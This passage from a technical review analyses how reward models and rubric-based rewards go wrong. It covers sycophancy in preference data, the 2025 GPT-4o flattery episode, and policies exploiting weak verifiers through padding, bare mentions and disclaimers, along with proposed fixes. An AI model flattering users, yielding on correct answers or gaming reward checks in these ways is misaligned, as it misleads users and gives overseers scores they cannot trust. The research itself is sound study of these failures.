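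Real choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Raters might prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, for instance, and no set of rewards can reproduce that. Shapira and colleagues bound the resulting error in the reward gap. If all the win probabilities, real and fitted, lie between 10% and 90%, and the fitted ones are off by two percentage points on average, the gap falls short of B by at most 0.22.

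### Gaps in open reward models

Shapira and colleagues then looked for these gaps in three open reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They took questions from factual benchmarks and added either a hint from the user ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 with an instruction to be accurate.

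Each of the three reward models gave agreeing responses the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The researchers then separated these prompts from those where agreeing responses had the lower average reward, and applied best-of-N to responses from a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the first group of prompts and fell on the second.

The two instructions may also have changed the style of the responses, for example by making supportive answers warmer or more confident. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment, so style may explain some of the gap. Some prompts also contained no false belief. In one template the user suggests the correct answer, and one sample prompt asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The 30 to 40% figure is therefore a rough estimate of how often these models reward false agreement.

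Sharma and colleagues had also found that optimizing against the reward model used to train Claude 2 had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N sampling made responses less likely to adopt a user's suggested answer or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, however, the policy repeated users' mistakes more often, and its feedback on their work depended more on whether they said they liked the work.

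### Contamination, deficiency or taste

A positive gap doesn't show why raters chose agreement. If they enjoy it or think it polite, agreement contaminates the reward. If they want the truth but can't check it, the reward is deficient. If the reward is meant to measure whatever raters like, rewarding agreement is not an error.

Contamination implies that a user's opinion can change the reward even when the reward model can identify the right answer. Fein and colleagues also tested their five reward models on four sets of questions, adding a user's wrong suggestion to questions where the model had favoured the correct answer. The models switched to the suggested answer in 12% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the question set. Ignorance of the answer can't fully explain this. Some deference might be reasonable where the correct answer had only a narrow lead, but not on most of the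 questions in a set.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide a smaller piece of evidence for contamination. They found that raters favoured agreeable responses more strongly when the user seemed less open to disagreement, although a user's openness has no bearing on whether a claim is true.

Deficiency alone would not produce a reward for agreement. If raters can't tell which answer is true and pick at random, their choices reward neither truth nor agreement. For agreement to be rewarded, something else must bias their choices toward it.

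Sycophancy could enter the reward through persuasive writing. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers convincing answers that endorsed a misconception, alongside answers that corrected it and explained why. The crowdworkers had not written the prompts and had no internet access. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot.

Claude 2's reward model scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. The sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used another reward model to choose each one from 4,096 attempts. The difficulty ratings came from Claude 2's estimates of whether each misconception was true,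 so a related reward model could be expected to do poorly on the hardest ones.

A reward model can also use agreement with the user as a proxy for truth, much as it used length as a proxy for detail. Suppose that users are right 80% of the time, and that raters always choose the correct answer. When one answer agrees with the user and the other doesn't, the agreeing answer wins 80% of the time. A reward model that can't distinguish true beliefs from false ones therefore learns to give agreement a bonus of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points. It applies this bonus to false beliefs too, so the reward is sycophantic even though the raters made no mistakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn of the same risk in datasets with many valid claims.

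Agreement is easiest to defend as a legitimate taste in Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answers they like. Even there, "what raters like" is ambiguous. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, suggest that people often prefer answers that agree with them without wanting a sycophantic assistant. Votes on single answers measure only which answers people prefer, not what kind of assistant they want. Taste also varies with the raters and their instructions, as the near-zero margin in Community Alignment suggests, and some raters may have no settled preference.

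The most direct evidence is for sycophancy entering the reward through contamination, because a user's opinion can override a correct score. Deficiency probably adds to the sycophancy whenever neither the raters nor the reward model can check the facts.

### Raters' beliefs and circumstances

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts. A rater who wrote a prompt based on a misconception is more likely than an independent rater to hold that misconception, and so to choose the answer that repeats it.

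The researchers did not test this, and the three datasets give it only partial support. Voters in Chatbot Arena are the users themselves, while the crowdworkers for HH-RLHF were asked to choose as if they had written the requests. The overall margin for agreement is slightly larger in HH-RLHF, contrary to the conjecture, but for invalid moral claims it is 20 points larger in Chatbot Arena. When the stakes for the user rose from low to high, the margin grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena and shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. The datasets also differ in their models, topics and participants, any of which could explain these differences.

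Confirming the conjecture would not show which fault is responsible. Authors may choose agreement because it pleases them, which is contamination, or because they believe the false claim and can't see the error, which is deficiency.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that stress or distressing material could also shift what raters reward, whether or not a response agrees with the user. Suppose half the labels come from strained raters who choose the more reassuring answer 80% of the time, and half from others who choose it 50% of the time. The average is 65%, so a reward model would give reassurance a bonus of 0.62 points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would only make this estimate more precise.

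Such a bonus would be contamination if reassurance made the answers no better. It could also raise sycophancy if reassuring answers tended to agree with the user. This is still a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and that little of it comes from people who compare responses.

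### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

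The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

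A signal can be useful on its own and still cause flattery to increase the total reward. Suppose the primary signal deducts 0.5 points for flattery and the thumbs signal adds 0.8. If the thumbs signal has half the weight of the primary one, flattery lowers the total by 0.1 points. If the two have equal weight, flattery raises it by 0.3. OpenAI has not published the actual weights or rewards, so outsiders can't check its explanation.

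The episode fits contamination best. The thumbs signal apparently rewarded agreeableness for its own sake, and the new mix of signals gave that reward too much influence. Much of the bad behaviour involved emotions and decisions, so raters' inability to check facts was probably not the main problem. But the signal was also deficient, because a rating given right after an answer can't reflect how the advice turns out.

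If the target is users' approval, the update could count as a success, because the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. OpenAI's own target was different, since its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and the results of its other automated behaviour tests generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of users' positive reactions.

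### How much comes from the reward?

Measurements from late 2026 suggest that much of a model's sycophancy is present before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models at successive stages of training. Each cell below gives the percentage of sycophantic responses before preference training, after it, and in the final model. On the opinion test, 50% is neutral.

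| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4, 48.0, 42.6 | 60.5, 63.8, 67.9 | 50.9, 45.1, 45.7 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 91.8, 91.8, 91.7 | 79.6, 81.8, 93.5 | 84.8, 92.0, 93.5 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 76.6, 74.2, 74.5 | 83.9, 87.9, 86.8 | 74.5, 73.7, 74.0 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. A later round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards produced the largest single increase after the first stage of instruction training, 11.7 points on OLMo 3's opinion test.

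These results don't rule out preference data as a source of sycophancy. The three models are all small, and they learned directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. Language models trained on preferences had also written much of the three models' earlier training data, so raters' tastes may have influenced them that way. Yang and colleagues also used the models' internal activations to score how sycophantic each training response was. In all three model families, the preferred responses in the preference data scored higher on average than the rejected ones.

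The average can also stay steady while responses to particular questions change a lot. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 30 models across 741 checkpoints, or saved stages of training. They gave each checkpoint a moral question and a first verdict they had written for it, then had a user object. Most models already yielded before the later training that turns them into assistants, and that training raised the average in some cases and lowered it in others.

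But those later stages largely determined which questions a model yielded on most. For Tülu 3 8B, predicting these questions from the checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error. Predicting them from another model trained from the same base removed only 19%. This fits Shapira and colleagues' experiment, in which optimization raised sycophancy on some prompts and lowered it on others. Huang and Cai did not measure rewards, so they can't say whether reward gaps caused the pattern.

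Sycophancy can also enter the reward without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony. They trained a small Llama model on rubrics that either emphasized or suppressed each value. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points more common with the emphasizing rubrics. Randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and decreased it in others.

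The same researchers found a larger effect that involved no reward. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. Fixing the reward would therefore not remove every cause of sycophancy.

### Penalizing agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose the smallest correction that stops optimization from increasing sycophancy. On prompts with a false belief, the developer deducts λ points from every agreeing response:

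λ = (1/b) × ln(M₁/M₀), or zero if this is negative

Here M₁ is the average of e^(br) over the base policy's agreeing responses, and M₀ is the average over its correcting ones. In the earlier example with mild and absurd responses, M₁ is 1.35 and M₀ is 1 at b = 1, so λ is 0.30. The deduction brings the share of agreeing responses back from 57% to the base policy's 50%, but it doesn't remove any sycophancy already in the base policy. The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to what uncorrected training would produce, among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the base policy.

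Calculating λ separately for every prompt would take too much computation, so the researchers suggest a single deduction for all prompts with false beliefs. They did not test either version in training. Both versions need a detector that recognizes agreement even when a response only implies it, and optimization may favour responses that the detector misses. The developer must also know which beliefs are false, and won't have that information if truth is missing from the reward because nobody could check it.

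Papadatos and Freedman had earlier tested a similar penalty. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a reward model's internal activations, to recognize sycophantic answers, and subtracted its score from the reward. They then used best-of-N, with N up to 32, to choose feedback on 300 poems. As N grew, the feedback depended more on whether the user liked the poem under the original reward, but less under the penalized one. The merit of a poem is partly a matter of taste, so this tested deference to opinions, not agreement with false beliefs. Papadatos and Freedman also caution that probes can be brittle.

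Removing agreement from a reward model's activations has given uneven results. Fein and colleagues found a direction in the activations that separated agreement from disagreement, and deleted it. On one set of questions, a small Qwen-based model then followed wrong suggestions in 30.2% of cases, down from 54.5%. On school mathematics, a Llama-based model followed them in 88.7% of cases, up from 75.6%.

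Sycophancy can be detected without knowing the correct answer, by checking whether the user's opinion changes the response. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a reward from a long rubric and fitted its weights to AI feedback. To score sycophancy, a grader compared each response with new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. The fitted reward favoured sycophancy. When the researchers penalized sycophancy instead, the trained models became much less sensitive to users' opinions, even on topics left out of training.

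This check tests for contamination directly, but it can penalize a model for learning from a user who knows something relevant. It also misses any false belief that the model already shares with the user, because the answer is the same with or without the user's opinion.

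## Can the two faults be separated in an experiment?

A learned reward model gets both its standards and its ability to apply them from the same choices, which is one reason the causes of length bias and sycophancy are hard to separate. With a rubric, the developer sets the criteria and a verifier applies them. Experimenters can therefore change the verifier without changing the criteria, or remove the criteria and keep the same verifier.

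The usual reward, as Shan and Shao (2026) define it in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, is a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. Developers often divide it by the total weight:

reward = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Each w is a criterion's weight, and each g is 1 if the verifier judges that the response meets the criterion and 0 if not.

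A verifier that credits responses for things they have not done contaminates the reward if its mistakes are systematic rather than random. A rubric that lacks a criterion for something valuable makes the reward deficient. The researchers who ran the experiments below do not use these terms, so applying them is an interpretation, and the fit is imperfect.

### Changing the verifier

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in four separate runs. Two runs used about 12,500 medical prompts and two used about 19,800 science prompts, each prompt with its own rubric. In each field, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. All other training settings were the same.

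The reference was a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that were not used in training. On the base policy's responses, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong verifier agreed on 92% in both fields. The panel and the verifiers judged the same responses by the same rubrics, so any gap between their scores came from differences in judgement, not from the rubric.

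Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the verifier now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel judges reject. If the verifier newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. A credit that only one or two judges reject does not count as wrong, so the rate is probably an underestimate.

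| Verifier | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

A rising rate alone does not prove that the policy was learning to exploit the verifier. When a policy runs out of real improvements, the verifier's ordinary mistakes make up a larger share of the few new credits, even if there are no more mistakes than before.

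The scores are better evidence. In medicine, the weak verifier's reward kept rising until about the end of training, but the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps and then fell to 0.36 by step 450. Scores on HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, also rose at first, from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, and then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong verifier finished at 0.316, close to its best score. The exploitation rate under the weak verifier increased by about as much in two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the first policy's small size does not explain the increase.

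The panel makes mistakes too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. The strong verifier matched the experts about as closely as the panel's members did. Some of the new credits that the panel rejected in the strong verifier's runs may therefore have been correct.

### What kind of fault is false credit?

The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 wrong credits, then sorted the explanations. The verifier had accepted part of a requirement as the whole in 36% of cases, treated something unstated as stated in 35%, and accepted a related idea or a mere mention of the right topic in 29%. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

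A verifier can cause either fault. If it credits a response with a claim when the response only mentions the topic, the mention contaminates the reward. The reward is deficient if a criterion requires a recommendation and a reason for it but the verifier checks only the recommendation, because the reason then has no effect. Changing the verifier therefore shows where a fault comes from more clearly than whether it is contamination or deficiency.

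A deletion test comes closer to measuring which fault is present. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) had GPT-5.5 edit each of 1,000 responses that a verifier had credited during training in two ways. One edit deleted everything that a criterion required, and the other deleted generic statements that did not help meet it. The table gives the share of credits that remained after each edit.

| Verifier | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
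|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

With GPT-4o-mini, deleting the content that was supposed to earn a response its credit removed that credit only 18% of the time. A reward that depends so little on the required content is close to deficient. Deleting generic statements removed the credit 7% of the time, which is weak evidence of contamination, since some of those verdicts may have changed by chance.

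The test probably understates contamination, because it deleted generic statements only from responses that still had the required content. In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after getting a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives, but the verifier gives credit to a response that only notes that guidelines differ between regions. Deleting both kinds of content at once would show how often generic statements earn credit when the required content is missing.

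An even cleaner test would plant a known fault. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CHERRL that does this for contamination, by giving the judge known biases and detecting when the policy starts to exploit them.

### Taking the rubric away

To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues kept the three panel judges and removed the rubric. They compared the base policy's responses with those of the medical policy trained under the strong verifier, on 500 prompts. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the base policy on 78.4%. The judges also rated each response from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

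| Quality | Base policy | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics' contents may explain this. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. Criteria for content a response should include had 90.2% of the weight, and criteria for errors and other things to avoid had 8.6%. About half of the weight was on specific statements, for example that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy.

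Training raised the share of "contain" criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can add these to almost any medical answer without any gain in medical knowledge. Responses also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

This looks like the harmful kind of deficiency, in which a missing part of the target competes with something the reward measures. Every added fact or disclaimer earns credit if it meets a criterion, but it also makes the response less concise, and few criteria reward conciseness. A small weight on avoiding errors is strictly misweighting rather than deficiency, but at 8.6% the difference hardly matters.

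The factual correctness score may have fallen partly because the responses were longer. The judges' instructions defined that scale by the number of errors, so a response with five or more false claims got the lowest score however long it was. Across training checkpoints, responses that met more of the "contain" criteria made more false claims, but the proportion of their claims that were false did not rise.

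The instructions also told the judges to rank a short, fully accurate answer above a long list with several errors. Even without a rubric, the judges had a target, and it gave considerable weight to brevity. A reader who wanted every relevant fact might prefer the trained policy more often than these judges did.

In 33% of the untied cases on HealthBench prompts, the judges preferred the trained policy with the rubric but the base policy without it. On the first set of prompts, the figure was 70%. HealthBench's rubrics put more weight, 22.5%, on things to avoid. But the researchers tested the same trained policy on both sets, so the lower reversal rate does not show that training on more balanced rubrics would do less harm.

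Comparing the four training runs gives a rough idea of how much each fault contributed. In medicine, the overall rating given without a rubric fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Better verification therefore removed 58% of the decline in medicine and 81% in science. The rest of the decline comes from both the rubrics' omissions and the strong verifier's remaining mistakes.

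Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a warning sign that responds to only one of the two faults. They show the policy the rubric, let it write responses, and measure how much less probable those responses are when the policy can't see the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. With the weak verifier, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's reward peaked. But the measure is based on the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the difference kept shrinking almost to the end, although judges without the rubric preferred the initial policy.

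The evidence that omissions are the cause is still correlational, because the researchers did not rebalance the rubrics and train again. They also ran each configuration only once and used only models to judge the trained policies.

### Keeping the criteria and changing the sum

A later study, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), ran a series of such retraining experiments and reached a different diagnosis. It gave Qwen3-4B, another small open model, medical training with rubrics from the same collection that Mahmoud and colleagues used, then scored the results in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question, which resemble the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether a response clearly states the need for emergency care. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both, and it agreed with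 physicians almost as well as they agreed with one another.

Ordinary training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained policy answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which is to avoid burying the referral in a long answer. The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time. The results below for trained policies are averages of three runs.

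| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, with new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, each all-or-nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

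Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but barely improved their appropriateness, so length alone did not explain why appropriateness had fallen. A KL penalty restored most of it only when the penalty was strong enough to keep the policy close to where it started.

Grouping the criteria worked better, recovering 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, or about a third. The researchers sorted each rubric's criteria into two to five groups without changing their wording, and the judge credited a group only if the response met every criterion in it.

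When criteria are grouped, a policy gains little reward from meeting an easy one until it can also meet the hard one. Suppose a rubric has two equally weighted criteria, a correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink fluids. The policy gets the decision right in 10% of its answers and includes the reminder in 20%, independently. Under a weighted sum, adding the reminder to every answer raises the average reward from 0.15 to 0.55. Under grouping, where an answer must meet both criteria to earn any reward, it raises the average only from 0.02 to 0.10. Once every answer includes the reminder, raising the share of correct decisions from 10% to 50% adds 0.20 under the sum and 0.40 under grouping.

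The fault that grouping repaired is closest to misweighting, because grouping changed only each criterion's weight relative to the others. It added no criterion for anything the rubric had left out and removed none that was irrelevant, so the improvement is hard to explain as a repair of either deficiency or contamination.

However, better weights should fix ordinary misweighting, and here they did not. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, and turned criteria that called for unnecessary tests into small penalties. If all criteria had started with equal weights, this would have raised the critical ones from 13.5% of the total weight to about 38%. Appropriateness stayed at 25.3. A weighted sum can't make the value of one criterion depend on whether another is met, so there may be no right fixed weight for the reminder to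 drink fluids, which helps a patient who has also received the right decision but can distract one who has not.

Grouping also changed the judge's task, not only how the score was calculated, and this may also explain the result. The judge applied the all-or-nothing rule itself, reading each group and returning one verdict. A judge that carelessly credits single criteria may be stricter when it has to decide whether a whole group holds. Having the judge return a separate verdict for each criterion, then multiplying the verdicts within each group, would have separated the two effects.

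### One reward, several faults

The researchers also tested the reward before any training by editing the base policy's answers to 300 clinical cases. The table gives the average change in reward on a 100-point scale.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | Rewritten groups with failure conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
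| Add a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Since a harmless paraphrase moves the reward by about one point, changes of that size mean little. Under the weighted sum, a bare name raises the reward by far more than its value to a patient justifies. Adding a needless test doesn't lower the reward because no criterion forbids it, which is deficiency. Deleting the most important advice barely lowers the reward, which is misweighting in the ordinary sense.

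Each of these problems needed its own remedy. Grouping stopped answers from earning credit for bare names. Answers lost credit for the needless test only after the researchers rewrote the groups and added failure conditions, such as delaying urgent care. Neither change did much for the key recommendation, perhaps because many answers already failed its group and so had no credit left to lose.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents its results as a correction to Mahmoud and colleagues, who blamed rubrics that leave important failures unspecified. Its own data support both explanations. In a further experiment, the researchers added one criterion to every rubric, asking the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The appropriateness scores were:

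| | Weighted sum | Rewritten groups with failure conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Original criteria | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| With the added criterion | 34.2 | 43.1 |

Adding the missing criterion gained 8.2 points under the weighted sum and 6.3 with the rewritten groups. Replacing the weighted sum with the rewritten groups gained 10.8 points without the new criterion and 8.9 with it. Each repair produced most of its gain even when the other was already in place, as one would expect if they addressed largely different faults. The separation isn't perfect, because the failure conditions also fill some omissions. The new criterion also covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria, so its success when measured against them is unsurprising. Together, the two repairs recovered only 61% of the loss.

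The balance between the faults also varies by subject. The researchers measured appropriateness in four fields with a common set of general criteria. Training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Grouping the original criteria helped in dialogue much as it had in medicine. In science, grouping recovered only about 3 points, while rewriting the groups recovered 7.5. Science rubrics are shorter and require things like derivations, which a policy can't supply just by naming something.

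### Adding what the rubric left out

If missing criteria cause the harm, the obvious fix is to add them. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, added two criteria to every medical rubric, one requiring every part of the response to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct. They also tried giving more weight to the existing criteria about things to avoid. As an alternative, they built a reward that measures how much of a response is worth having.

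This reward, called FORK, splits the response into sentences. Each criterion has one unit of credit, which it divides equally among the sentences that help to meet it, so five sentences making the same point get a fifth each. A grader sets the amount of credit that a sentence needs to count as necessary, and separately judges whether it is true. *Precision* is the share of sentences that are both necessary and true, and the reward combines it with coverage:

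reward = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

If padding raises coverage from 0.30 to 0.40 but halves precision from 0.50 to 0.25, the reward falls from 0.38 to 0.31.

GPT-5.4 scored the trained policies on medical prompts. The win rate is how often it chose their responses over the base policy's when it was given no rubric.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Precision | Win rate | Length (characters) |
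|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Weighted sum | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| With two added criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| With more weight on things to avoid | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The two added criteria covered exactly what had gone missing, but they hardly helped. In one example from the weighted-sum run, the policy answered a question about coughs and allergies, signed off with good wishes, and then started a new answer, repeating this several times. If every response to a prompt contains some padding, they all fail a criterion that forbids padding, so the criterion gives no higher reward to the response with the least. FORK rewards each reduction in padding, so the policy can improve gradually.

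The weight of the criteria may also have mattered. The criterion that worked in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* made up between a sixth and a third of the total weight. Medical rubrics in this collection average about 30 criteria, so adding two of ordinary weight would make them only about a sixteenth of the total.

FORK adds a missing part and also changes how the parts combine, but Ryu and colleagues also tested a simple average of precision and coverage. Precision was slightly higher than with FORK, at 55.3%, and coverage was lower, at 26.2%. The gain in precision therefore came from measuring precision, while FORK's formula mainly protected coverage.

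The win rates depend on the judging instructions, which are the same ones Mahmoud and colleagues used and favor short, accurate answers. Under different instructions, FORK's policy still beat the base policy 84.8% of the time. It remained less concise than the base policy, but the judge preferred it mainly because it was more complete and safer.

### Dropping criteria and revising them

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues randomly leave out some of the rubric's criteria during training, without adding any new ones. At each training step, they make a new selection for each prompt and score all responses to that prompt on the remaining criteria. A trick that satisfies one criterion is therefore rewarded only some of the time.

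The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade them on other benchmarks every 20 steps. For the 8-billion-parameter model, dropping about half the criteria raised the average score from Sonnet late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The best scores during training were about the same with and without dropping criteria in medicine, and only 2.3 points apart in science, so the main effect was a smaller decline later in training.

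Randomly dropping criteria doesn't change their average relative weights, so it can't correct misweighting, and it can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. It seems to reduce the exploitation of false credit. In science, the share of criteria that the verifier credited and the stronger judge rejected fell from 37.3% to 29.5%. Since the stronger judge also worked from rubrics, the experiment could not show whether qualities outside the rubrics improved.

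Dropping about 60% of the criteria in medicine lowered the stronger judge's score to 27.7%, slightly below the result without dropout. Yang and colleagues suggest that the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what matters, in which case too much dropout itself creates a deficiency. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most lowered the score to 27.0%, also below the result with the unchanged rubric. They suspect that this weighting concentrates training on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

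Many rubrics also repeat the same requirement in several criteria. One medical rubric, for a question about the usual age for an elbow injury in children, had three criteria about the upper age limit. If each is dropped independently half the time, all three are dropped together only one time in eight, and otherwise a trick that satisfies them still earns reward. Dropping similar criteria as a group removes all three half the time. This raised the stronger judge's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across two fields and three model sizes. Nearly all of these results come from single training runs.

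Fan and Yoon tried to prevent false credit in the judge's scoring. Their judge separately scores whether the response meets each criterion, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it, and only the lowest of the three scores counts. Between stages of training, their method also rewrites ambiguous criteria and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this raised accuracy on HealthBench's hard questions to 13.0, compared with 10.6 for ordinary training on the original rubrics.

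Removing the two evidence checks, along with a related limit on unsupported claims, lowered the score on that test by 1.2 points. Freezing both the wording and the weights lowered it by 3.2. Freezing the wording did more harm than freezing the weights on that test, but less on a set of questions about dental X-rays. Unclear criteria and wrong weights therefore seem to be separate problems, though each configuration was run only once.

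When Fan and Yoon trained a new policy on the final, revised rubrics from the start, it scored only 9.0 on the hard HealthBench questions, barely above the untrained model's 8.8 and below what ordinary training had achieved with the original rubrics. The revised rubrics were therefore not simply better measures. Fan and Yoon suggest that criteria adjusted to a policy's mistakes late in training may give a different signal at the beginning.

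## What happens when one contaminant is removed?

Most corrections for length bias or sycophancy remove one trait's influence on the reward and leave the other traits' weights unchanged. This would be enough if traits varied independently, but many are correlated. For example, admitting doubt takes words, so answers that sound certain may tend to be shorter.

Suppose the reward is a + s + k, where a is accuracy, s is length and k is how confident the answer sounds. Only accuracy belongs to the target. As in the earlier worked example, each trait is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a pressure of b moves each trait's average by b times its covariance with the reward. Length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5, and accuracy is independent of both.

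| Reward | Change in accuracy | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + s + k | +b | +0.5b | +0.5b |
| a + k | +b | −0.5b | +b |

Deleting length from the reward doubles the growth in confidence, although the weight on confidence stays the same. The reward for length had slowed this growth by favouring longer answers, which tend to be less confident. In general, deleting a trait with weight c changes the average of every other trait by −bc times its covariance with the deleted one. If length and confidence had a correlation of +0.5 instead, the deletion would reduce the growth in confidence from 1.5b to b.

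Removing length from the reward can make confidence grow faster, even if the two are unrelated. This happens when a developer trains to a fixed KL divergence instead of a fixed β, because more of that KL is then available for the remaining traits. With three independent traits, accuracy and confidence would both rise 22% more than before.

### A length penalty that raised confidence

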